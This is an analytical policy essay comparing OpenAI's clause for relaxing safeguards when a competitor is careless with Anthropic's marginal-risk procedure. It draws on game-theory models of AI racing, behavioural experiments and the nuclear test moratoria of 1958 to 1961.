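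The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats security and safety separately. Williams and colleagues think the security commitment appears to let a company assess its risks relative to open models. They find it less clear whether the safety commitment, which covers how a model behaves and how people can use it, allows the same. Their reading deserves some weight because one of them, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the code as a vice-chair.

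The difference makes sense because an open model can substitute for stolen weights but doesn't help a company control its own system. A comparison limited to open models is also easier to check.

Another passage of the code, which METR reproduces, requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, and lets them add other suitable metrics, such as estimates of risk. A competitor's release doesn't change a model's own capabilities, so it wouldn't change a tier based only on them. A company might still try to account for competitors' models in its risk estimates, which the passage neither mentions nor forbids.

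### The case for marginal risk, and the objections

Much of the research in favour of marginal risk concerns open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, wanted to know how much such models add to dangers that already exist, and found the research at the time insufficient to say for misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because each had examined a different part of the problem. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the method they proposed:

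- Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
- Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
- Analyse the defences that exist without them.
- Present evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the weights.
- Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
- State the uncertainties and assumptions.

This method requires far more of a company than OpenAI's condition does. Before relaxing its biological safeguards, a developer that followed it would have to check, for example, whether laboratories that sell DNA screen their orders and whether they could cope with more attempts. OpenAI does not commit to any of these steps. Research that supports careful comparison therefore offers only weak support for a clause that does not specify a method.

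*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It concedes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. It also warns that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. Williams and colleagues report that the forum has also warned of "risk creep" from the way companies use the concept of added risk.

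Critics object that other dangerous industries do not excuse carelessness in this way. *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of a hypothetical laboratory whose poor security creates a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that finding a second, equally careless laboratory would not make this acceptable. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

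Regulated industries do compare new risks with existing ones, and Williams and colleagues mention two examples. Under one principle in European transport regulation, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In biosecurity, officials may consider one more laboratory a small added risk if several already work with the same virus. Neither example offers much support for a relaxation clause. The transport principle compares a new system with accepted practice, whereas OpenAI's clause starts from a competitor that has fallen short of accepted practice. The laboratories work under strict outside oversight, while OpenAI would approve its own adjustment.

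One legal objection draws on cases where a harm has several causes. Williams and colleagues give the analogy of a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to make him ill. Each mine's owner can argue that he would have fallen ill without its contribution, yet some courts would hold all five liable. A developer that relaxed its safeguards might be held liable in a similar way, and its earlier precautions would make it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the danger. But courts in such cases are deciding who should pay for the harm. They can hold every owner liable and still accept that no single owner could have prevented the illness, which is what matters when calculating marginal risk.

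*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search can be useful. It rejects comparison with every available model, because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread and developers could use them to justify progressively more dangerous ones. Defenders of this broader comparison can answer that without it, a company might spend months on a filter that stops almost nobody when the same effort could have prevented more harm elsewhere, for instance in detecting new pathogens. That answer is strongest if the company does redirect the effort, which OpenAI's clause does not require.

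## The minimum level, the public announcement and the approval

If OpenAI confirms that a competitor is careless and judges that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk, it must still stay more protective than the competitor, share information to support that claim, and publicly acknowledge the change. Anthropic sets no minimum level of protection when it argues from marginal risk, and relies instead on rules about what it must report and who must approve the report.

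### How much more protective OpenAI must stay

OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", but doesn't say by how much. If OpenAI's full safeguards blocked 90 out of 100 dangerous requests and the competitor's blocked 5, OpenAI could relax its own until they blocked only 6 and still meet the condition. If it had to keep half of its original 85-request advantage, its safeguards would have to block at least 48.

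The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is easiest to meet when the competitor has almost no safeguards. For example, if a competitor released a dangerous open-weight model, almost any filter OpenAI kept would be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk would then stop OpenAI from reducing its safeguards to nearly the competitor's level. That condition would also be easier to meet, because more would-be misusers could use the released model instead.

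The minimum depends on one competitor, not on the industry as a whole. Suppose two rivals sell equally dangerous models, and one blocks 60% of requests while the other blocks 5%. If OpenAI used the clause because of the second rival, it could make its safeguards much weaker than the first rival's and still keep its promise.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI has to compare overall protection or each type of safeguard separately, since "a level" could mean either. A competitor might guard its weights well but let anyone use its model without a filter. If only overall protection counts, OpenAI could let its security fall below the competitor's and argue that its better filters make up for it, even though filters don't stop someone who has stolen the weights.

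OpenAI could avoid this problem by comparing its safeguards with the competitor's separately for each way a deployment could lead to severe harm. It already compiles a Safeguards Report for its own models that lists these ways, the safeguards against each, and how well they work. It could add the competitor's safeguards to the report and require its own to be better in every case, though it has not promised to do so.

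Even OpenAI's starting level is hard to determine. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, calls the standard for High capability "super vague" and finds it unclear how much assurance against misuse would suffice. It also says the security principles are too general for anyone to judge from them how secure OpenAI is.

OpenAI's promise to "share information to validate this claim" could make up for some of the vagueness, but OpenAI does not say who would receive the information. It uses the word "publicly" only for the acknowledgement, so it could arguably meet this condition by briefing a government or an outside evaluator in confidence. Confidentiality would sometimes be justified, because a detailed account of how a rival's filters fail would help people misuse the rival's model.

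The information would be useful only if it covered both companies. If OpenAI published only the share of dangerous requests that its own safeguards block, readers would have nothing to compare it with. The same outside testers could attack both systems and publish the two success rates without their methods. This would work for filters but not for weight security or internal monitoring, which the testers could not examine without the rival's cooperation.

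### What OpenAI must announce

OpenAI must "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment", and one sentence saying that it was adjusting its cyber safeguards might be enough. The condition does not require it to name the competitor, describe the weaker safeguards or publish its risk assessment. In practice, OpenAI would probably have to name the competitor to convince the public that it was still the more careful of the two.

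OpenAI apparently must announce an adjustment before making it or at the same time. The framework makes acknowledgement a condition of the adjustment, and its words "are making" do not suggest an adjustment that is already complete. In its blog post, OpenAI lists public acknowledgement among the things it would "first" do. Neither text sets a notice period, so OpenAI could announce an adjustment in the morning and release the less protected model that afternoon.

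The acknowledgement matters most for changes that don't coincide with a product launch. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but the security controls it requires for models at the High level also apply during development. If it relaxed those controls for an unreleased model, the acknowledgement might be the only public sign of the change.

A specific announcement would let others challenge OpenAI's judgement. The competitor could reply that OpenAI had misjudged its safeguards, and researchers could test how far OpenAI's own protection had fallen. Governments would learn that a dangerous system was available with weak protection and that OpenAI was weakening its safeguards in response. Executives may also be slower to weaken safeguards if they know they will have to defend the decision in public. A vague announcement would achieve much less, because governments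 could not contact the competitor without knowing which company OpenAI meant.

The announcement, however specific, gives nobody outside OpenAI the power to reverse the decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework, which OpenAI itself investigates.

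Since writing the clause, OpenAI has also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks. It did so in late July 2026 and divided the team's biological and cyber work among other teams, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian technology site iXBT. The framework remains in force, but no single team now has the job of assessing these risks.

Some consequences would be permanent even if public criticism led OpenAI to reverse its decision. For example, if someone stole a model's weights while security was weaker, restoring the old controls would not undo the theft.

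### Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure

Anthropic has to explain much more than OpenAI does. Its extra reporting duties apply if it determines that AI systems such as its own impose a high absolute level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. Under its policy, the Risk Report must then cover:

- what Anthropic knows about how its models' capabilities and safeguards, both current and future, compare with those of relevant competitors
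- how these comparisons affected its risk assessment
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and public policy
- what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

Anthropic also has to analyze the benefits of going ahead, whereas OpenAI's clause only requires a finding that weaker safeguards would do little extra harm. The item on advocacy is weaker than the old footnote, in which Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic now only has to report what it did, even if that was very little.

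Ordinarily, the chief executive, Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the scaling officer as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report as well.

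Anthropic does not define "a major role", and the scaling officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so McCandlish could help decide whether he and Amodei need anyone else's approval. But the board and the trust receive every Risk Report and internal feedback on it, so they could object if a report seemed to depend on competitors' conduct more than management admitted.

Approval might also come after Anthropic has acted. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model, so it can start using a new model internally between reports and review that decision in the next one. If a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of it sooner, but the policy does not expressly extend the marginal-risk procedure to these analyses. The policy also does not expressly require the board and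 the trust to approve an argument before the company acts on it. They would be a much stronger check if their approval had to come first.

Outside experts have a limited role. When a full external review takes place, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The board and the trust could approve a report before seeing those comments, although Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before approval. Anthropic also commissions a review of its compliance with the policy roughly once a year. That reviewer could check whether the board and the trust had given their approval, but not the quality of the argument they approved.

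External review is compulsory if the trust requests it, or if a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model. A recent determination by Anthropic shows how uncertain the second condition can be. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The determination does not appear to meet the second condition yet, because the policy requires a particular model to have crossed the threshold.

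Outside review can still produce useful disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A similar review of a marginal-risk argument could make a reviewer's disagreement with Anthropic public, but it would not stop the company from going ahead.

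### Acknowledging high absolute risk

In all its Risk Reports, Anthropic must also acknowledge when it views a model as posing significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. Suppose a new model would create a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe if no other AI system existed, but competitors' models already create that chance and the new one raises it only to 5.2 per cent. Anthropic could argue that its model adds just 0.2 percentage points, but if it considered 5 per cent significant, it would also have to acknowledge that the model poses significant absolute risk.

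It also has to analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations to the industry. Where relevant, it must say whether it meets the recommended standard of protection. Readers could then see how far the company is from the standard it thinks everyone should meet. OpenAI only has to acknowledge the adjustment, so it could announce weaker safeguards without saying whether the remaining risk was high.

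The duty depends on Anthropic's own assessment, and the public version of a report may omit sensitive evidence. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and could notice if the public version was misleading.

| | OpenAI's relaxation clause | Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
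| What the public learns | That OpenAI is making an adjustment; OpenAI may share the supporting information more narrowly | The comparison with competitors and its role, the benefits of continuing, and advocacy efforts, with possible redactions |
| When | Apparently no later than the change, but with no notice period | In the next Risk Report, possibly after Anthropic has begun to use the model internally |
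| Time limit | None | None, but Anthropic must assess the risk again in each Risk Report that covers the model |
| Duty to restore safeguards | Only as far as needed to stay ahead of the competitor | None specific to marginal risk |
| Outside confirmation | None required | External review in some cases, without a veto |

Neither company promises to restore its safeguards if the dangerous competitor leaves the market. If a rival withdrew the unprotected model that had led OpenAI to relax its filters, the clause would not clearly require OpenAI to repeat its assessment. Anthropic would at least have to reconsider the question in its next Risk Report.

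### The documents written for California and the European Union

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no clause that depends on what competitors do, but its rules on amendments could still affect how OpenAI uses the one in its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI makes a material update to the Frontier Governance Framework, it must present the update to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU code. It must also record the changes and its justification in a changelog, which it publishes within 30 days, so the public might learn of the change up to a month after it took effect.

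Suppose OpenAI responded to a rival's open-weight release by no longer requiring several people to approve access to its own unreleased weights. The legal document lists that requirement among its security measures, so OpenAI would probably have to update the document and publish a justification, which the relaxation clause does not expressly require. The document describes safeguards against misuse much more generally, as monitoring, classifiers and other techniques suited to the model, so the description would still be accurate if OpenAI made a filter less strict.

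The legal document also comes closer to imposing a duty to reconsider. When OpenAI accepts the risk of a model, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. If it relied on a competitor's model being available, the withdrawal of that model would be an obvious condition to list. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must reassess the risk and update its report on the model as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Reassessment might lead OpenAI to restore its safeguards, but only if it concluded that the risk had become unacceptable.

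Anthropic likewise keeps its legal duties separate from its voluntary policy. In a list of complaints reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin says that the company's Frontier Compliance Framework is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. His criticism does not settle whether the framework contains a competitor-conditional clause. But if he is right, Anthropic would not need one for internal deployment, because the framework sets no binding limit there that would require an exception.

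Anthropic must publish each new version of its voluntary policy by the day it takes effect, which is sooner than OpenAI has to disclose changes to its legal document. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to the governance and review of Risk Reports. If Anthropic weakened its marginal-risk procedure, outsiders could find the amendment in both the published policy and a Risk Report.

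## What the clauses do to competition between developers

Developers can read one another's frameworks, so a clause about competitors may change how those competitors behave. A company can plan its actions around whether it expects a rival to loosen its safeguards after a careless release or to match a careful one. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps to work out the effect. This depends largely on whether a developer would still want to cut its safeguards if it knew that its rivals were keeping theirs.

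### Two games with different answers

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the view they oppose as a payoff table for two powers deciding whether to race to artificial general intelligence. The same numbers fit two developers deciding whether to keep their safeguards. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps its safeguards | B cuts them |
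|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts them | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If developer B keeps its safeguards, developer A gets 4 by cutting its own and 3 by keeping them. If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 0 by keeping. A therefore does better by cutting, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both cut and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both kept their safeguards.

A conditional promise changes nothing if the developers play this game only once. Suppose A promises to keep its safeguards if B does. If B keeps its safeguards, A does better by breaking the promise, for a payoff of 4, and B can see this in advance. The promise would work if B chose first and something forced A to copy B's choice, because B would then get 3 for keeping its safeguards and only 2 for dropping them. But a developer that can amend its own framework is not bound that tightly.

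The game becomes an assurance game if a developer that cuts its safeguards alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because an accident would ruin it or because customers would leave.

| Assurance game | B keeps its safeguards | B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A cuts them | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each developer does best to keep its safeguards if the other does, though cutting them is still the best response if the other cuts. Cutting gives A a payoff of 2 whatever B does, so A will keep its safeguards only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same (3 × ⅔ = 2). A credible conditional promise can raise A's confidence above that level, and neither developer has a reason to break such a promise as long as the other keeps it.

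### Which game developers are in

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. They acknowledged that competitive pressure stopped any one company from slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports the petition and describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The petition fits an assurance game equally well, because a developer that is careful alone gets nothing in either table. Altman's remark that slowing down is "in everyone's interest" also fits both games, since in each one both developers prefer the 3 they get when both are careful to the 2 they get when neither is.

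Stronger evidence would come from a developer that already knew its rivals were careful. If it kept costly safeguards that no customer or competitor could check, such as monitoring of its internal models, it would be behaving as in an assurance game. Internal papers showing that it weighed the sales it could win by loosening its filters would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. A request for an agreement with penalties might suggest the same, since reliable information about rivals is enough in an assurance game, while a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties. This evidence is weaker, because the company might just be unsure which game its rivals were playing.

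Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that racing is a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but with these numbers it still never does worse than holding back. The two choices have equal payoffs if the rival holds back (3 against 3), and racing has the higher payoff if the rival races (1 against 0). The payoff for racing alone would have to fall below 3 to give a true assurance game. They also intend their numbers only as a ranking and write mainly about states, so these payoffs can't establish which game companies are in.

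The clauses' effect on competition may differ from one danger to another. A developer could win customers by dropping a filter that annoys them, even if its rivals kept their filters. It has much less to gain from weak control over a model that might ruin its own business.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formally models this dependence on danger. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves so that capability stays level with safety.

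The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race. In one of their examples, safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and a firm's own progress affects its profit twice as strongly as its rival's does. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by changing course alone. Of the two simple strategies, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is below 0.5, and only pacing is when it is above 1. Both are equilibria between those values, as in an assurance game. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a slight lead over a rival determined to race earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races too and 0.3396 if it slows down. It therefore prefers to race, although both firms would be better off pacing. A conditional promise is most useful in this middle range.

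### Repeated play and mistaken retaliation

Developers release models repeatedly, so even if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they won't necessarily cut their safeguards. Each can follow a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, keeping its safeguards as long as the other developer does and cutting them permanently once the other cuts its own.

Let *w* be the weight that a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. If it keeps its safeguards for ever, it gets 3 in every round. If it cuts them, it gets 4 once and 2 in every later round. Keeping is at least as good when

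3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to *w* ≥ ½. So the next round must count at least half as much as this one. A company that expects the next model to decide the whole contest gives later rounds little weight, and the threat of retaliation will not restrain it.

Whether the threat works also depends on how soon the rival notices. If a developer can cut its safeguards for *k* rounds before its rival finds out, the condition becomes *wᵏ* ≥ ½, so with a delay of four rounds, *w* must be at least 0.84.

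Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for models that firms keep internal. If the danger is in a middle range, firms can sustain pacing only when the gap between internal development and deployment is short enough. A firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to that gap times the difference between full speed and the speed of safety research. If the gap is six months and safety research advances at half speed, the lead is three months of development at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by making internal progress visible sooner.

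Their firms learn of each other's progress late, but what they learn is always accurate. Real developers will sometimes wrongly conclude that a competitor has been careless, as the earlier calculation of false findings showed. Suppose that two developers both play tit for tat, which means copying the other's previous move. Both are keeping their safeguards when A wrongly concludes that B has cut safeguards. A cuts in the next round. In the round after that, B copies A's cut, while A copies B's earlier restraint and restores its safeguards. They keep alternating in this way, so each gets 4 in one round and 0 in the next, for an average of 2, the same as if both had cut permanently.

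A developer could wait for two bad observations in a row before responding. It would retaliate by mistake less often, but a rival that understood the rule could cut its safeguards every other round and get an average payoff of 3.5.

Lowering safeguards is also an odd kind of retaliation. A country that answers a tariff with a tariff aims the harm at the offender's exporters, though it also hurts its own consumers. If OpenAI weakened its filters against biological misuse, the victims of any attack would include people with no part in the dispute. The offender might lose little if it gives away its model's weights, since OpenAI's weaker filters would not reduce its sales. A commercial rival might lose more if weaker safeguards let OpenAI release sooner or charge less.

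OpenAI's clause probably does little to deter competitors from carelessness, and OpenAI does not present it as a punishment. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, so it cannot threaten to make the world much more dangerous if a competitor is careless. Ruling out that threat is a good reason to keep the condition, even though it weakens deterrence.

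### How the least careful developer sets the limit

OpenAI's minimum-level condition, the promise to stay more protective than the careless competitor, limits how far the company can relax its safeguards. To see what happens when more than one company has such a clause, suppose a single number could measure how protective each developer's safeguards are. Developer A is at 10, B at 8 and C at 3, and all three have comparably dangerous models. A and B each have a clause like OpenAI's and change their safeguards in whole-number steps. Each judges that its own change would add little to the overall risk.

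| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| A relaxes because of C | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| B relaxes because of C | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C improves to 6, and A and B must stay above it | 7 | 7 | 6 |

C does nothing in the first three rows, but its level determines how far A and B can drop. Without C, A could cite only B and drop to 9 at most, and B could not cite A at all. If a fourth developer arrived with a comparable model and safeguards at 1, A and B could both drop to 2. The limit for all of them is just above the level of the least careful comparable developer, so it depends heavily on which systems count as comparable.

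The minimum does prevent developers from undercutting one another indefinitely. Under Anthropic's former footnote, which had no minimum, A could have dropped to 2. With the same clause, C could then have cited A and dropped to 1. OpenAI's wording prevents this because A and C cannot each be more protective than the other.

A mistake can still lead both companies to lower their safeguards. Suppose that A and B both have safeguards at level 10, and A wrongly concludes that B is at 4. A drops to 5. B correctly observes this and uses its own clause to drop to 6. Neither company was careless at the start, but A is now less protected than B. If A discovers its error, it must raise its safeguards above B's or stop relying on the clause. If A does not discover the error, B's lower level may seem to confirm A's mistaken belief.

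### How matching reverses the direction

If A, B and C had instead each promised to match their most careful competitor, B and C would have to rise to 10. A's effort would then improve safeguards at three companies instead of one. Proposals for reciprocal carbon prices rest on similar reasoning.

Anthropic's main matching commitment is narrower than this. If B had made this commitment and C was close to having a highly capable model, the commitment would not apply because C is careless, and B could stay at 8.

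If all three developers are at 3 and each promises only to match the best, they can stay at 3 for ever without breaking a promise. For matching to start, one developer has to move first and accept the disadvantage of being careful alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the first mover gets nothing for one round instead of 2. If its rival reliably matches it from the next round on, it then gets 3 in every round. Moving first is worthwhile if 3*w* ≥ 2, that is, if the next round counts at least two-thirds as much as the present one. If the rival might not follow, the first mover needs to care even more about the future.

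A developer that hopes to set a standard has to be able to prove what it has done, so it must spend money on evidence as well as on safeguards. If developer A's safeguards are at level 10 but outsiders can verify only level 6, developer B has no reason to move from level 8.

### Models of racing, and what information does

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so a team can improve its chances of winning by being less careful. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. The number *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind if another team succeeds, while at *e* = 1 it considers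 that as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With full enmity and *µ* = 2, the chance is zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five.

In this example, the race is more dangerous when the teams know more. With two teams, the formulas give a 33 per cent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. In the second case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

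The ranking of public and private information can reverse, making public information safer, when enmity is lower and capability matters less than risk-taking. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with public information, 78 per cent with private information and 50 per cent when the teams have no information.

This result bears on proposals to publish comparable measures of capability, such as perplexity. A leader that learned its lead was small might take more risks, and under Anthropic's policy the same discovery could end the company's promise to delay. The result is less relevant to evidence of safeguards, because the teams in the model choose their precautions once and can't see or respond to each other's. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do respond to what they see, which is why transparency about capabilities helps them. Information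 about rivals is more useful when it lets a developer react to a broken promise than when it only shows how much risk the developer must take to win.

Later models also make different assumptions about who bears the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need many rounds to reach their goal, and the risk falls on the developer that chooses to be unsafe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that a catastrophe at one company would destroy the value of all of them, so each company keeps the whole benefit of going faster but bears only part of the added danger.

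Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power that each could devote to capability research, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing companies accept another month of delay only if it removes about 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. Most of the difference comes from competition for a commercial prize.

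These figures are illustrations, not predictions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, then set the strength of competition so that the model reproduced that racing speed. He attributes either 91 or 39 per cent of the extra risk to competition for the prize, depending on the order in which he removes the causes.

Two of Gan's findings are still relevant to the clauses. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, and in his main case they barely respond to a small slowdown. When he makes every company spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, they respond by putting more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 per cent. Developers that matched one another's safeguards but not one another's speed could lose part of the benefit in the same way.

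### What experiments add

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything, and the maximum probability of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

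The experiment did not support either of its two preregistered hypotheses. Players did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the opponent's previous move was the best predictor. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, because when both players had just played safe, falling behind was significantly linked to unsafe choices only if the analysis controlled for each player's first move.

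The experiment supports the idea that people copy carelessness, but not the idea that a conditional promise would stop them, because players could not make promises. Mutual caution was also less attractive than in either table above, since two safe players earned 1 each per round while two unsafe players earned 2 each. The risk fell only on the player who took it.

Other experiments test conditional promises directly, although not in AI. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos study groups whose members can contribute to something that benefits everyone. Each member sends two messages of the form "I will contribute *x* units if the total is at least *y*". Suppose three developers each offer 2 units towards a shared defence if the total is at least 6. If all three do so, each contributes 2. If one refuses, the condition fails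 and nobody contributes, unless the other two have used their second message to offer 1 unit each if the total is at least 2. They would then still fund some of the defence without the third.

Oechssler and colleagues prove that if group members keep improving their offers without exposing themselves to exploitation, the group eventually reaches an outcome where nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. They also tested in a laboratory experiment whether people behave this way. In earlier laboratory tests where people could only contribute or not, groups that could make conditional offers contributed significantly more than groups that could not.

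People do not always cooperate conditionally when they have no such mechanism. *Cycles of Conditional Cooperation in a Real-Time Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* measured how many other contributors each player waited for before giving more. Roughly 20 per cent of plays showed conditional cooperation, and this pattern stayed stable even as contributions declined.

The mechanism works because it collects the offers and carries them out together, so nobody has to move first or trust the others to contribute. The clauses have no equivalent. Google DeepMind's 2025 statement that adoption "may depend on" the rest of the field did not specify which safeguard the company would adopt or how many other developers had to adopt it. To use this idea, developers would have to state both exactly and let a third party confirm that the condition had been met.

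### Where real developers differ from the models

Real safeguards cannot all be measured on one scale, so two companies can each honestly believe they are the more careful one. The models also treat a company as a single decision-maker, but the employees who signed the July petition may value restraint more than their managers do, and a board may see the payoffs differently from either group.

New competitors can also enter. The threat of permanent retaliation works between two firms that expect to keep competing, but it does little to deter a start-up that plans to release one model and sell itself, or a group that publishes weights for reasons other than profit. As more developers reach a dangerous level of capability, at least one of them is more likely to have nothing to lose from retaliation.

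Fudenberg and Koh, like Gan, count only what the companies themselves would lose in a catastrophe, so what is best for the developers could still be far too dangerous for everyone else. To address this, governments can change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of slightly more than 2 units for any developer that cut its safeguards would make caution the better choice, whatever its rival did.

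## Nuclear test moratoria that depended on other states

In the models of repeated play, a player retaliates whenever its strategy requires it. Governments that suspended nuclear tests on condition that others did the same have been less consistent. Several times, a rival tested and the government that had set the condition did not resume testing. But in 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing even though the two governments it was negotiating with had not tested for almost three years.

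A test moratorium is a halt to nuclear testing that a government declares for itself. The government can end it without anyone else's consent, just as a developer can end a voluntary safety framework.

### The condition that Eisenhower did not use

On 22 August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year while the nuclear powers negotiated a ban, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union" (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). He said the United States could then extend the halt one year at a time, but only if an agreed inspection system was working and the powers were making progress on wider arms control.

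The Soviet Union had stopped testing earlier that year and had asked the United States and Britain to follow. They refused, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained about it in a text that the United Nations distributed. In the autumn, Western monitors counted four Soviet explosions north of the Arctic Circle. TIME reported that Moscow radio said the country had been "forced to resume" testing.

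Eisenhower's condition, read strictly, had therefore failed before the talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The United States stopped testing that day anyway, with a series of tests unfinished, and Britain stopped too. The Soviet Union then carried out two more tests in the first week of the talks.

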